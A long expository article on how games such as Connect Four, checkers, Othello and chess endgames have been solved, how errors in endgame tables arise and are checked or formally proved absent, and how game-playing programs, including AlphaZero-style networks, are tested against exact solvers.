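Böck describes a position with fifty bits, one for whose turn it is and seven for each column. The lowest empty cell of a column is marked with a 1. Below it, a 1 stands for the first player's disc and a 0 for the second player's. Each column needs a seventh bit because the marker on a full column sits above the top cell. A set of positions can then be represented as a function that takes the fifty bits and returns yes if the position is in the set and no if it isn't.

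A *binary decision diagram* is a flowchart that answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits. Each node tests one bit, with one arrow to follow if it is 0 and another if it is 1, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". To keep the chart small, the program stores only one copy of any identical parts and removes any node whose two arrows lead to the same place.

The set of all fifty-bit strings with an even number of 1s has 2⁴⁹ members, or about 563 trillion. To recognise one, we only have to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so the chart needs at most two nodes per bit and 99 altogether. Sets of Connect Four positions are less regular, but Böck could still represent all 4.5 trillion positions with about 60 million nodes. The way a position is written as bits matters a lot. With an older 85-bit encoding, the same set took 95 million nodes, and 128 GB of memory was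 not enough to solve the game.

A program can combine these charts directly. From the charts for two sets, it can make one for the positions in both or for those in the first but not the second. It can also make a chart of all the positions one move away from a set. Böck's program first works forwards from the empty board to find the set of positions after one disc, after two, and so on up to 42. Then it works backwards from the full boards and sorts each set as follows:

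1. An unfinished position is a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent.
2. Any other unfinished position is a draw if some move leads to a draw.
3. Everything else is a loss.

This is retrograde analysis applied to whole sets of positions at a time. It does not need the counts of unresolved moves, because every move adds a disc, so play can never return to an earlier position.

Of the seven opening moves, the centre column wins, two draw, and four lose. The table gives only the result of each position. That is enough to win from a winning position, since the board fills up after 42 discs, but it doesn't show how to win quickly. Böck therefore added an alpha-beta search, which confirmed in 9.2 seconds that the first player's win takes 41 moves, counting both players'. Without the table, the same search took 128 seconds.

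Takizawa used Böck's table to measure how many positions each level of solution covers in this game. He gave the search perfect information about which move to try first, so the figures for the weak and semi-strong levels are close to the lowest achievable.

| Discs on the board | Positions in a weak proof | Positions in a semi-strong solution | All legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
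| 2 | 7 | 13 | 49 |
| Any number | 96,450,672 | 342,134,570 | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The weak proof contains only the winning first move and the seven replies to it. A semi-strong solution must also work for a careful player who goes second, so it includes all seven first moves. It includes thirteen positions with two discs on the board, because the seven replies to the centre move and the best reply to each of the seven first moves have one position in common.

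The weak proof covers about one legal position in 47,000. A first player who follows it never needs the others, but someone analysing a game between two beginners will almost certainly need positions it doesn't cover.

### Meeting in the middle: checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a complete table. A University of Alberta team led by Jonathan Schaeffer worked on the game, with interruptions, from 1989, and announced in 2007 that it is a draw with perfect play. According to Müller's summary, they worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

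"Checkers Is Solved" describes a database that holds the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, computed by working backwards from the end of the game. There are about 39 trillion of these positions, and their results compress to 237 gigabytes. They make up only one in 13 million of all checkers positions, but players must capture whenever they can, so games get down to ten pieces fairly soon.

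Working forwards, one program kept the top of the proof tree and used proof-number search to choose which positions to examine. It sent them to other computers, an average of about fifty in the last year. Each computer first ran an alpha-beta search with Chinook, the team's checkers program. If that did not settle the position, it ran a form of proof-number search. These searches continued until they reached positions in the endgame table.

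The proof comes down to nineteen openings, each three moves long, and their number shows how differently a proof treats the two sides. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible moves. To show that Black can at least draw, the team chose one of them and dealt with all seven of White's replies, which made seven openings. To show that Black cannot win, they needed only one good white reply to each of the other six first moves. For five of these, White's reply forced Black to capture in a particular way, so one opening was enough. For the sixth, White's reply left Black seven continuations, which added seven more. (Another reply to the sixth move would have required only one opening, but human experts thought it lost for White, so the team avoided it.)

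The stored tree has about ten million positions. For each of these, the program searched roughly ten million more, and the team did not have the tens of terabytes needed to save all the searches. When someone follows a line to the end of the stored tree, the program has to repeat the search from there, which takes about two minutes.

As with any weak solution, the proof need not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, because the search could stop looking for a winning reply once it had found one that draws. The exact result becomes available again when ten pieces are left.

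Othello is larger still. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any lines of enemy discs that they enclose, and the usual estimate is about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution, also a draw. His computation had three stages:

1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with fifty empty squares, treating mirror images as the same and leaving out positions with no legal move. The Othello program Edax estimated the result of each.
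2. From these he selected 2,587 positions that would be enough to prove a draw if his predictions about them were correct.
3. To prove those predictions, he searched down to positions with 36 empty squares and had Edax solve them exactly. Whenever a result differed from its estimate, his program worked out which further positions it now needed. In the end there were 1,505,367,525.

Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to do this, an average of a billion for each position it had to solve. At the speed Takizawa reports, that is around twenty seconds per solved position on one 4 GHz processor core, but some took far longer.

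A surprising amount of this work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. Takizawa concludes that no threshold would have made it safe to skip these positions and trust Edax's quick estimates, and suggests that the estimates may be especially poor in positions that rarely occur in real games.

The program that plays from this solution looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to compute the rest. So the stored results cover less than half the game, and the solution depends on Edax solving each endgame correctly. Because some endgames need so much computation, Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. He reports that the program is certain to win after some early mistakes by the opponent, but he does not guarantee that it will exploit a blunder in general.

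The result is also less certain than the one for checkers. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), a blog post from the month after the announcement, noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. Richard Delorme, the author of Edax, said in ernest's (2023) forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* that he had read Takizawa's changes to the program and approved of them. He did not repeat the computation, and it seems nobody has since.

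Takizawa later computed a semi-strong solution for a six-by-six board. A player needs only 97 million stored positions to play perfectly, about a quarter of one per cent of the 43 billion that the computation went through to prove that the play is perfect. When he tried to list every legal position instead, he ran out of storage after about 4.5 trillion, with the board only two-thirds full.

### No table at all: Collapsi

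A strong solution need not be stored if a computer can work out the answer quickly enough. Collapsi, a game that Mark S. Ball released in 2025, is played on sixteen cards laid face up in a four-by-four grid. Each player has one pawn, which starts on a jack and moves one space on its first turn. After that, it must move exactly the number of spaces shown on its card. A pawn that leaves one edge of the grid comes back on the opposite side. When a pawn leaves a card, that card is turned face down and neither pawn can enter it again, so the game lasts at most fourteen moves. The first player who cannot move loses.

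In *Collapsi is strongly solved*, Young (2026) used only alpha-beta search to the end of the game. His program finds a best move from any position in milliseconds (20 in the abstract, 0.4 in the main text). The solution is strong because it covers even positions reached through bad moves by both players. Young sees little point in building a database.

He also solved every possible deal. Symmetry reduces the number of deals to 15,765,750, and solving them all took 92 minutes on twenty cores. If every deal is equally likely, the first player can force a win in 77.7 per cent of them. Under an earlier version of the rules, in which each player could choose to move one to four spaces on the first turn, the figure was only 37.5 per cent. Someone playing by the old rules who consulted the new solution would often be wrong about who is winning.

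Tromp's solution of Connect Four stores some results and searches for the rest, which places it between Young's program and Böck's table. All three are strong solutions, but they differ in how much they store and how long a player waits for an answer.

### Chess

Chess players have complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings and pawns. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ such positions, and the most compact tables take up 18.4 terabytes. In one seven-piece position, checkmate takes 549 moves if we ignore the fifty-move rule.

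Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about ninety. The free chess site Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky have published a partial eight-piece set, announced in Lichess' *Op1*, which takes up 63 TiB (about 69 trillion bytes). It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can get past the other without a capture, but leaves out those where one side has only a king and one pawn.

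Limiting the set to eight-piece chess positions in which two opposing pawns face each other makes the computation possible. To solve positions with pawns, a program needs the values of the positions that follow every promotion, and a pawn can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. One ordinary-looking ending, with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, depends on 175 different eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to eight, but would make some of the program's values wrong. When two pawns face each other, neither can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. Other pawns may promote, but the facing pair remains, so the game stays inside the set. The program can therefore solve the whole set without needing the values of any other eight-piece positions.

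The tables cover about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions. These are only 1.3 per cent of the legal positions with eight pieces, but about half of those that occur in real games. The share is higher in real games because the starting position has eight pairs of facing pawns, and at least one pair often survives.

The new tables record the distance to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. They do not account for the fifty-move rule, so some of the wins may be draws under that rule, and the site shows when this is uncertain. They also leave out castling, which affects less than 0.2 per cent of positions.

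Lichess says complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a chess game starts with 32 pieces. Chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Even if we could compress these positions as well as Böck compressed Connect Four, a table of their results would be about 10²⁹ times as large as the new Lichess tables.

A weak solution would require searching far fewer positions, as it did in checkers and Othello. No one knows how few, because that depends on how good the moves available to a proof are and how quickly a search would find them. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks faster computers may not be enough without new theoretical ideas.

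The strategy-stealing argument gives the value of Hex without a search. Claude Shannon noticed that a similar argument would work in chess if players could pass. If White had no good move, White could pass and leave Black in the same situation, so White could always get at least a draw. The argument fails in real chess because passing is not allowed.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a quick general method exists. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for a version of chess on an n-by-n board, every possible method of perfect play takes time that grows exponentially with n. In Nim, by contrast, a short calculation gives the right move however many objects are in the piles.

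The theorem rules out a fast rule that works for any arrangement of pieces on boards of every size. It does not set a minimum amount of computation for solving the ordinary eight-by-eight board, which has finitely many positions and where some special pattern might still help. Ordinary chess is hard to solve in practice because it has so many positions and there is no known way to avoid examining most of them.

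The table below sets out what a player can still rely on, in each game, when somebody makes an unexpected move.

| Game | Level of solution | Size | When play leaves the expected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Strong | 4.53 trillion positions in 89.6 GB | The table gives the result of every position, whoever made the mistake. Finding the fastest win takes a search. |
| Checkers | Weak, and strong for ten pieces or fewer | About 5 × 10²⁰ positions, with 39 trillion in the endgame table | After an opponent's mistake, the player still has at least a draw, but the proof may not show a win. After the player's own mistake, there may be no guarantee until ten pieces remain. |
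| Othello | Weak, without independent confirmation | About 10²⁸ positions, with 1.5 billion solved at 36 empty squares | After an opponent's mistake, the player still has at least a draw, but may miss a win. After the player's own early mistake, the stored results may not help. |
| Six-by-six Othello | Semi-strong | 97 million stored positions | The solution gives the best reply to any mistake by the opponent, but need not cover positions that arise after both sides have gone wrong. |
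| Collapsi | Strong | 15.8 million deals and no table | The program works out a best move from any position in milliseconds. |
| Chess with up to seven pieces | Strong, apart from castling and earlier repetitions | About 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions | The tables give the result after any move. |
| Chess with eight pieces and a facing pair of pawns | Strong within this set, apart from castling and the drawing rules | About 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions in 63 TiB | Every move leads to another position in the set or to one with seven pieces, so the result is still available. |
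| Chess from the start | Unsolved | About 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions | There is no proven line to leave, and no guarantee until the game reaches one of the endgame tables. |

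## Whether the solution itself is correct

The endgame table behind the checkers solution holds 39 trillion results. Reading them at one per second would take more than a million years, and reading an entry does not show whether it is right. Anyone who relies on such a table needs other grounds for trusting it, such as tests it has passed or a proof.

### How endgame tables have gone wrong

In *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (2009), Hurd and Haworth collected the errors that people had found in endgame tables, mostly for chess. They sorted them into errors in defining the problem, running the computation, and using the results.

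If a game is defined incorrectly, the computer correctly solves a slightly different game. In 1987 Jaap van den Herik and two colleagues computed a table for a chess ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn. They had no tables for some of the simpler endings that can follow, so they wrote rules of thumb instead, and another researcher later found mistakes in the results. Another program assumed that the winning side always makes the capture that ends a phase of play, so some of the distances in its tables are one move too long, counting each player's moves separately.

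The best-known case is the KNNK bug, named after the chess shorthand for king and two knights against king. If the longest forced win in an ending took only one move, a program called FEG failed to record the positions in which a player was already in checkmate. The bug affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables, and many of the six-piece tables that Marc Bourzutschky made with the program before he noticed it. A program building a larger table looks up the results of captures in smaller ones, so an error can spread from one table to another.

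Even plain English can be ambiguous. Haworth recalls a British computer company that designed an instruction to repeat a step "while" a condition was true. The factory was in the north of England, where "while" commonly means "until". Haworth was one of the few people to notice the problem in time.

Errors of computation can come from software or hardware. Eugene Nalimov made the chess tables that most people used at the time, and for a while his published counts of drawn positions were too low by multiples of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. His program kept the count in 32 bits, which cannot hold a larger number. (Hurd and Haworth knew of no errors in the tables themselves.)

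*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) reports a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash, network errors and operator mistakes. The team protected its files with *checksums*, short numbers calculated from the data that almost always change if the data changes. At least once a month, a checksum showed that a file had not copied correctly. The team also stored a checksum with every 1,024 bytes of the table, which exposed a subtle bug in their program and some disk failures that the operating system had not reported. Still, parts of the table occasionally failed the final check even though the logs recorded no errors.

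Readers can still misinterpret a correct table. Ken Thompson's early chess tables record either how soon White wins or that White does not win, so a reader cannot tell a draw from a White loss. When White is to move, they also give a distance one move shorter than today's usual count. This difference nearly led to a systematic error in a book on endings by the grandmaster John Nunn.

Some tables give the distance to checkmate, and others give the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth show how a program can go wrong by confusing the two. White has a queen against a rook and can safely take the rook. Before the capture, the table gives a distance of one move. Afterwards, only checkmate can end the count, and that can take ten moves. A program that reads both numbers as distances to checkmate rates the capture as a slower win, so it keeps giving check instead of taking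 the rook.

In the 2002 World Computer-Checkers Championship, the program Kingsrow lost a game it should have drawn because its code misread an undamaged table. The loss put it out of contention for the title. Conversely, David Bronstein won an adjourned chess game in 1975 with help from a table that contained errors. A table with a few wrong entries can be very useful to a player, but it cannot support a claim about every position.

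To prevent errors in use, Hurd and Haworth recommend that every file include a description of what its entries mean, a checksum, and a record of how its makers produced and tested it.

### Why a table can agree with itself and still be wrong

The usual test compares each entry in the solution's table with the entries for the positions one move later. A won position must have a move to a position the opponent loses. In a lost position, every move must lead to a position the opponent wins. A drawn position must have a move to another draw and no winning move. Tsan-sheng Hsu and Ping-Yi Liu describe this test in *ICGA Journal*, vol. 25, no. 3 (2002), along with a way to divide a table so that a computer needs only a small part of it in memory at a time.

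The test took about 40 per cent of Schaeffer and colleagues' running time because it repeats most of the work of building the table. They also compared each part of the table with the parts they had finished earlier, since a test confined to one part can miss a result that the program copied wrongly from another.

In October 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice finished their own table of checkers positions with up to eight pieces. When they and Schaeffer's team compared results, they found differences in the seven-piece positions. A few thousand entries in the table used by Schaeffer's program, Chinook, were wrong, even though they had passed all of his team's tests.

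For example, suppose a game contains two positions, A and B. White's only legal move at A leads to B, and Black's only legal move at B leads back to A. Neither player can win, so both positions are draws.

Now suppose that the table lists A as a win for the player about to move, and B as a loss for the player about to move. A passes the test because it has a move to a position that is lost for the opponent. B passes because its only move leads to a position that the opponent wins. In terms of values, the test requires

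v(A) = −v(B) and v(B) = −v(A).

The correct answer, 0 and 0, satisfies both equations. But so do +1 and −1, and −1 and +1.

A correct program for retrograde analysis would leave both positions as draws, because nothing would justify labelling either one a win or a loss. But suppose a memory fault marks A as a win while the program is running. The program then treats A as newly solved and subtracts one from the number of unresolved moves at B. That number reaches zero, so the program labels B a loss. The label on B now justifies the label on A, so the test does not detect the error. Schaeffer and colleagues do not say what caused the error in Chinook's table, so it may not have been a memory fault.

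Storing each position's distance to the end of the game exposes the false labels. A won position must be one move further from the end than the nearest lost position it can reach in one move, and a lost position must be one move further than the most distant won position it can reach in one move. If B is n moves from the end, A must be n + 1 moves from it, and B must then be n + 2 moves from it, which contradicts the starting assumption.

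The same reasoning applies to a whole table. If every entry passes the test with distances, a winner who follows the decreasing distances must reach a finished position, where the rules determine the result. All the wins and losses are therefore correct. The draws are also correct, because the player to move in a drawn position has no winning move but can always reach another draw.

Storing distances takes a lot of space. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded only wins, losses and draws, and the 13 trillion positions they had solved by 2003 fitted into 148 GB. At one byte per distance they would have needed 13 TB, and they thought that even generous compression would leave 1.3 TB. Trice and Dodgen, in *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers*, describe a smaller table that includes distances.

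In a game where positions cannot recur, such as Connect Four, checking each entry in the table against the entries one move later, and finished games against the rules, is enough to show whether the table contains an error. If a wrong entry agrees with the entries one move later, at least one of those must also be wrong. The same applies to that entry, and so on until the board is full or someone has won. The rules determine the result of a finished game, so the chain of errors must stop at an entry that fails the check.

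### Comparing independent tables

Even a test with distances is reliable only if the testing program has the rules right. Nalimov's test shared 80 per cent of its code with the program that built his tables. It found some faulty tables, but if the shared code had left out a legal move, the test would have repeated the error instead of detecting it. A table built with code that someone else wrote from scratch is much less likely to contain the same mistake.

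A spot check would probably not have found the errors in Chinook's table. There are about 35 billion checkers positions with seven pieces, so a few thousand errors is roughly one position in ten million. Someone who checked a million positions at random would have had about a one-in-ten chance of finding an error.

Hurd and Haworth write that this comparison revealed errors on both sides, and cite Schaeffer and colleagues, but that paper mentions errors only in Chinook's table. Schaeffer and colleagues twice offered to exchange results with another group that was computing the nine-piece table, and apparently the ten-piece one, but the group declined. Schaeffer's team said they did not know whether their own tables were correct, and hoped that somebody would repeat the work.

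Comparing totals is quicker than comparing individual entries, but a difference between totals does not always indicate a mistake. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a programmer of chess tables who posts as syzygy (2026) found 27.5 million fewer legal positions for queen and rook against queen and rook than Kirill Kryukov had, probably because Kryukov included positions in which castling was still possible.

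For four knights against a queen, syzygy's new program matched Kryukov's total of 20,322,111,804 positions. Syzygy's old program had seemed to be missing 51,750 positions, even after he allowed for the 24 ways of ordering four identical knights. He traced the difference to how the old program counted positions that are symmetrical about a diagonal of the board, which doesn't affect the values. A matching total also doesn't show that the values are right, since two programs can count the same positions but give different winners for them.

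| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Damage to a file in copying or storage | Anything that was already wrong when the program calculated the checksum |
| Each win, loss or draw against the next positions | Most isolated errors | False results that support each other in a loop, and mistakes in the rules |
| The same test with distances | False loops as well | Mistakes in the rules |
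| An independent table, entry by entry | Most errors that only one team has made | Mistakes that both teams have made |

None of these checks would have helped Kingsrow, whose table was correct.

### Does an error far from the start matter?

When Schaeffer's team announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw, they argued that an undetected error would probably not change this result. If a position forty moves from the start (counting each player's moves separately) had the wrong value, the error would have to carry back through all forty moves to affect the value of the game. The team considered the chance of this vanishingly small.

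To see why, suppose the proof lists this position as a draw when it is really lost for Black. Black could avoid it by playing a different drawing move at any of about twenty earlier turns. The game is a loss for Black only if White can force play into this position or some other lost one. If Black had an even chance of finding another drawing move at each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of finding none would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

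This depends heavily on how often there is another drawing move. If the chance of one at each turn were only one in ten, the error would carry all the way back about 12 per cent of the time. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so a player often has just one legal move. The team did not put a number on the probability.

The argument also works best for a single, isolated error. A bug can produce many errors at once, so the alternatives that would otherwise preserve the result may be wrong too. The checkers team used Kishimoto and Müller's remedy for the false results that come from ignoring a game's history, but another bug could be just as widespread. The team also compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis. This is reassuring, but it covers only the lines that people had already studied, which are a tiny part of the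 proof.

Even if we accept the argument, it supports only the claim about the game's value. A program that follows the proof also needs the value of each position in it to be right. The opponent can make any reply, so they can steer the game into a position that the proof wrongly lists as a draw. The program will enter it and lose, even if a different move ten turns earlier would have drawn.

The argument does not work for a strong solution, which has to be correct for every position. Chinook's few thousand wrong entries were wrong whether or not they affected the result for the starting position.

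### Proving a table correct

A stronger approach is to write the rules of the game in a formal logic and prove that the table follows from them. Hurd did this in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) for every chess ending with up to four pieces and no pawns. He used HOL4, a *theorem prover*, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules of logic. Programmers can add elaborate tools to search for a proof, but a small core has to check each step, and according to Hurd and Haworth, this core is typically a few hundred lines long.

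Hurd first defined two-player games in general by their legal positions, each player's moves, and the positions that the first player has already won. He then defined the positions that White can win within n moves. Next he wrote out the rules of chess without pawns or castling, in about sixty definitions. For example, a rook attacks another square if the two squares are on the same file or rank and every square between them is empty. Some of the requirements are so obvious that nobody would normally mention them, such as that all the pieces must be on the board, but Hurd notes that without this one his definitions would describe chess on an infinite board.

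Hurd stored sets of positions as binary decision diagrams, as Böck later did for Connect Four. The program started with the checkmates and worked backwards, proving at each stage that the new set contained exactly the positions White can win in the corresponding number of moves. One of the resulting theorems covers king and rook against king with Black to move. White can give checkmate within 16 moves from any such position that White can win, and at least one position requires all 16.

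The proof also showed where an ordinary program might stop too soon. With a king, queen and rook against a king, White to move can always give checkmate within six moves, and after six rounds the program finds no new wins. But if Black captures the queen, the game becomes king and rook against king, where the win can take 16 moves. To prove that nothing was missing, the program had to continue for 16 rounds and then show that the final set matched the set after six.

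The computation took just over five hours on a desktop computer and covered about 807 million positions, counting mirror images separately. The seven-piece chess tables in use today cover more than 500,000 times as many, and Lichess has a partial set for eight pieces.

A proved table still depends on things that nobody has proved. Hurd's theorems rely on a separate program to handle the decision diagrams, and HOL4 does not check that program's calculations. The hardware also has to work during the computation, the file has to stay intact afterwards, and whoever uses it has to read it correctly.

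The rules written in logic also have to match the rules of chess. Hurd tried to make his definitions as natural as possible, so that a reader who knows the logic could easily check them against the laws of chess. His definitions of the basic moves are closer to a beginner's book than to the official wording. Mistakes are still easy to overlook. The appendix to his paper defines a move with a list of conditions joined by "and", followed by "simple move or capture" without brackets. By the usual convention in logic, the conditions before the "or" would not apply to captures, so a player could make a capture that left their own king in check. The brackets are probably missing only from the printed version, since Hurd and Haworth report that his results agree with Nalimov's.

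Comparing a table with others is still useful after a proof, because it tests whether the rules are right. For king and two knights against king, Hurd's table has 1,232 positions that White wins with White to move, and 240 in which Black is already in checkmate. FEG missed checkmates of this kind. More than twenty years later, syzygy reported 77 and 15 for the same ending. Hurd's figures are sixteen times as large, as they should be, because he counted eight rotations and reflections of each position and treated the two knights as different pieces.

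Hurd proved each table correct separately. He and Haworth thought it more promising to prove that a program can produce only correct tables, but in 2009 they considered this too much work for anything except critical systems. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, a post from October 2023, describes such a program, written in another theorem prover. The proof shows that the program lists a position as a win in n moves if and only if it is one, so all the positions it leaves out are draws.

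The Coq program's definitions address the problem of A and B. A win has to be built up in a finite number of steps from a finished position, so two positions that lead only to each other can never count as won. A draw doesn't have to be built up from a finished position, and can consist of moves that repeat forever.

The proof assumes that the structure used to store the positions works correctly, but the running program uses a component from the programming language OCaml for this, which the proof does not cover. The author tried the program on an old Roman game in which three hunters try to trap a bear, and thought the current version would probably not be feasible for chess endings with more than four pieces.

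For larger tables, it may be easier to prove that the testing program is correct than to prove the program that builds the table. If a table includes distances, passing the test described above is enough to establish every result in it, whatever bugs or memory faults occurred during the build. Someone would need to prove only that a fairly short testing program applies the rules correctly and checks every entry. This would require extra storage for the distances and a full pass through the table.

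## Testing players against solved games

Anyone with a correct solution to a game can use it to judge any player of that game, including one that has never consulted the solution. The conclusions they can draw depend on which positions they test, and they can test every position only if the game is small.

### Checking every position

The ten networks that Garrido Merchán had a language model write from the rules are unusual because we can say what each part does. A unit adds up its inputs, subtracts a fixed number, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the inputs are three facts about a tic-tac-toe board, each 1 if true and 0 if false: X has the top left cell, X has the top middle cell, and the top right cell is empty. If the unit subtracts two, it outputs 1 when all three facts are true and 0 otherwise, so it detects a winning move for X.

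The language model wrote units for all the tactics it could name and ranked the tactics. Each tactic counts at least a hundred times as much as the one ranked below it, so no collection of minor advantages can outweigh a win. The network plays the move with the highest score.

These rules sometimes pick a bad move. In Dots and Boxes, for example, players draw lines on a grid, and whoever completes a box claims it and moves again. Completing a box is usually right, but it is sometimes better to decline one and get more later. The model added units for such cases, each of which recognises one exact position and overrides the rules there.

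| Game | Positions | Exceptions stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to seven | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to seven | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four on a 4 × 5 board, with three in a row to win | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello on a 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 |

For these six games, the checking program started from every unfinished position and followed the network's moves and every legal reply to the end of the game. The networks never did worse than the oracle's value for the starting position.

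This establishes the guarantee claim for each network. The move claim also holds, because a network always makes the same move in the same position and there are few enough positions to list.

The small Connect Four board took about 100 seconds to check. At that speed, the same computer would take nearly 140 years to check the 4.5 trillion positions of the full game.

### How independent is the oracle?

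Checking a network against an oracle will not reveal a mistake they share. Garrido Merchán's oracles share no code with the networks, and he also compared his oracles for the two chess endgames with outside sources. His position counts for king and rook against king matched a published count exactly, and the longest forced win takes sixteen moves, as Hurd proved.

An oracle written as separate code can still share the network's errors. When other language models repeated the exercise, one wrongly assumed, in both its network and its oracle, that a lone king could never capture an undefended rook. The network passed a check of every position for illegal moves because that check looked only at the network's own moves. The error appeared when the model played out whole games.

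Another model declined to claim perfect play in Dots and Boxes because its network received the lines already drawn but not the score. Of the 4,096 patterns of lines, 875 can arise with more than one combination of score and player to move. The score should be part of the position by definition, since it affects who wins, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. Always aiming for the largest possible share of the remaining boxes also gives the best available final result. A third model tested 5,101 combinations of pattern and score and found no conflict between the two aims.

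### Chess endgames: keeping the win without winning

The networks for the two chess endgames have no table of exceptions. Garrido Merchán tested them in every legal position with the network to move (175,168 for king and rook, 144,508 for king and queen). He then ran 3,000 complete games of each endgame against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network.

| Test | King and rook | King and queen |
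|---|---|---|
| Makes a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Gives checkmate when one move is enough | 84.9% | 100% |
| Gets closer to checkmate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Wins the complete game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network gives its rook away in 58.5 per cent of games. The queen network does not leave its queen where the king can take it, or cause a stalemate, in any of the 144,508 positions. Those are the only ways a lone king can escape a loss, so every move the network makes keeps the win. The network therefore satisfies the optimality condition in every position, but it still fails to win in nine games out of ten. It moves from one won position to another without reaching checkmate, even when it has thirty moves, three times as many as the longest forced win requires.

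A property that holds at every position, such as never losing the queen, also holds throughout every game. A player that makes progress towards checkmate at 39 per cent of positions may still never deliver it, because the opponent can keep choosing replies that lead to the other 61 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on the opponent. One of the other models built a king-and-rook network that checkmated one particular defender 61.79 per cent of the time. Garrido Merchán's study found that this network wins against every possible defence from only 8.66 per cent of positions. The same model also built the exact network, which stores an entry for every position and wins from each in at most sixteen moves.

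On full-size Connect Four and Othello boards, the networks again had to play without a table of exceptions. The Connect Four network won more than 99 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 games against a program that searched four moves ahead.

### AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe

Most game-playing networks are trained, and nobody can tell what their parts do just by inspecting them. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a network takes each position and produces a *policy* output, which gives a probability for each move, and a *value* output, which estimates the result. A search uses both to decide which lines of play to examine before each move. The program trains by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the policy output towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value output towards the result of the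 game.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained their own version of AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe. They then played it against a perfect player, an oracle, in 1,000 matches. The program moved first in some and second in others, and they concluded that it played optimally. Because tic-tac-toe is small, they could also compare the program's value estimate with the true value in every legal position.

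Many of the estimates were wrong. In roughly 4 per cent of positions, the value output was close to the opposite of the truth, such as a confident prediction of a loss when the player to move could win. In some of these positions, the policy output still picked the winning move.

The errors were largest in positions that had come up rarely or never in training. A program that plays well against itself soon stops reaching positions that follow a blunder, so it gets little practice at evaluating them. When Grupen and colleagues started each training game from a random position instead of an empty board, the large errors almost disappeared. They note that this method does not scale to more complex games.

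The program could play well with such poor estimates because its search looks a few moves ahead and can find a win that the value output misses. Good moves early in the game also keep the program away from the positions it evaluates worst. The 1,000 matches are therefore good evidence for the guarantee claim from an empty board, but almost none about positions that neither the program nor the oracle would enter. Someone who used the value output to analyse a game between two children could get many wrong answers.

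Grupen and colleagues also looked for these errors in Connect Four, where they could not check every position. They made a trained program play against itself and always take the move it rated worst, which led to positions that normal training would have neglected. In 100,000 games they collected 52,768 different positions near the end of the game where the program's estimates were seriously wrong. This number does not measure how common such errors are, because the method was designed to find them.

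### Marking every move: Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used an exact solver to check each move that an AlphaZero-style program made in Connect Four. They trained three copies from different random starts and recorded 60 games in which the program played both sides. Of the 2,165 moves, 1,700 (78.5 per cent) agreed with the solver. Every game contained at least one mistake, and the first came on average at about the second move.

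These games lasted about 36 moves. If each move had an independent 78.5 per cent chance of being right, only about one game in 6,000 would contain no mistakes, so we should expect a score of 0 out of 60. Even a program that was right 99 per cent of the time would make at least one mistake in about 30 per cent of its games.

The 78.5 per cent makes the program look somewhat worse than it would under the definition of an optimal move used here. Kong and colleagues' solver also counts a move as wrong if it wins more slowly than necessary or loses more quickly. They set out one game move by move, which lets us separate the two kinds of mistake. The solver objects to eight of its 39 moves. Three of these only change how long the game should last, and the other five change its value:

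1. The first player opens near the edge instead of in the centre, which turns a win into a loss.
2. On move 10, the second player lets the win slip to a draw.
3. On move 11, the first player turns the draw back into a loss.
4. On move 14, the second player lets the win slip again.
5. On move 22, the second player turns the draw into a loss.

The first player goes on to win, as would happen with perfect play. If Kong and colleagues had recorded only who won, they would have seen nothing wrong with this game.

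The program was also trained on only about 14,000 games, compared with the 7.5 million that Grupen and colleagues used for Connect Four, so the figures do not show how well a program of this kind could play with more training. They are still an example of how a solver finds mistakes that cannot be seen in the results of games.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second version with an extra penalty for giving low probability to the moves the solver rated best. It played its games without the solver. Agreement rose to 84.9 per cent and the first mistake came later, at about the sixth move on average, but there were still no perfect games.

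### Chomp, and two samples that disagree

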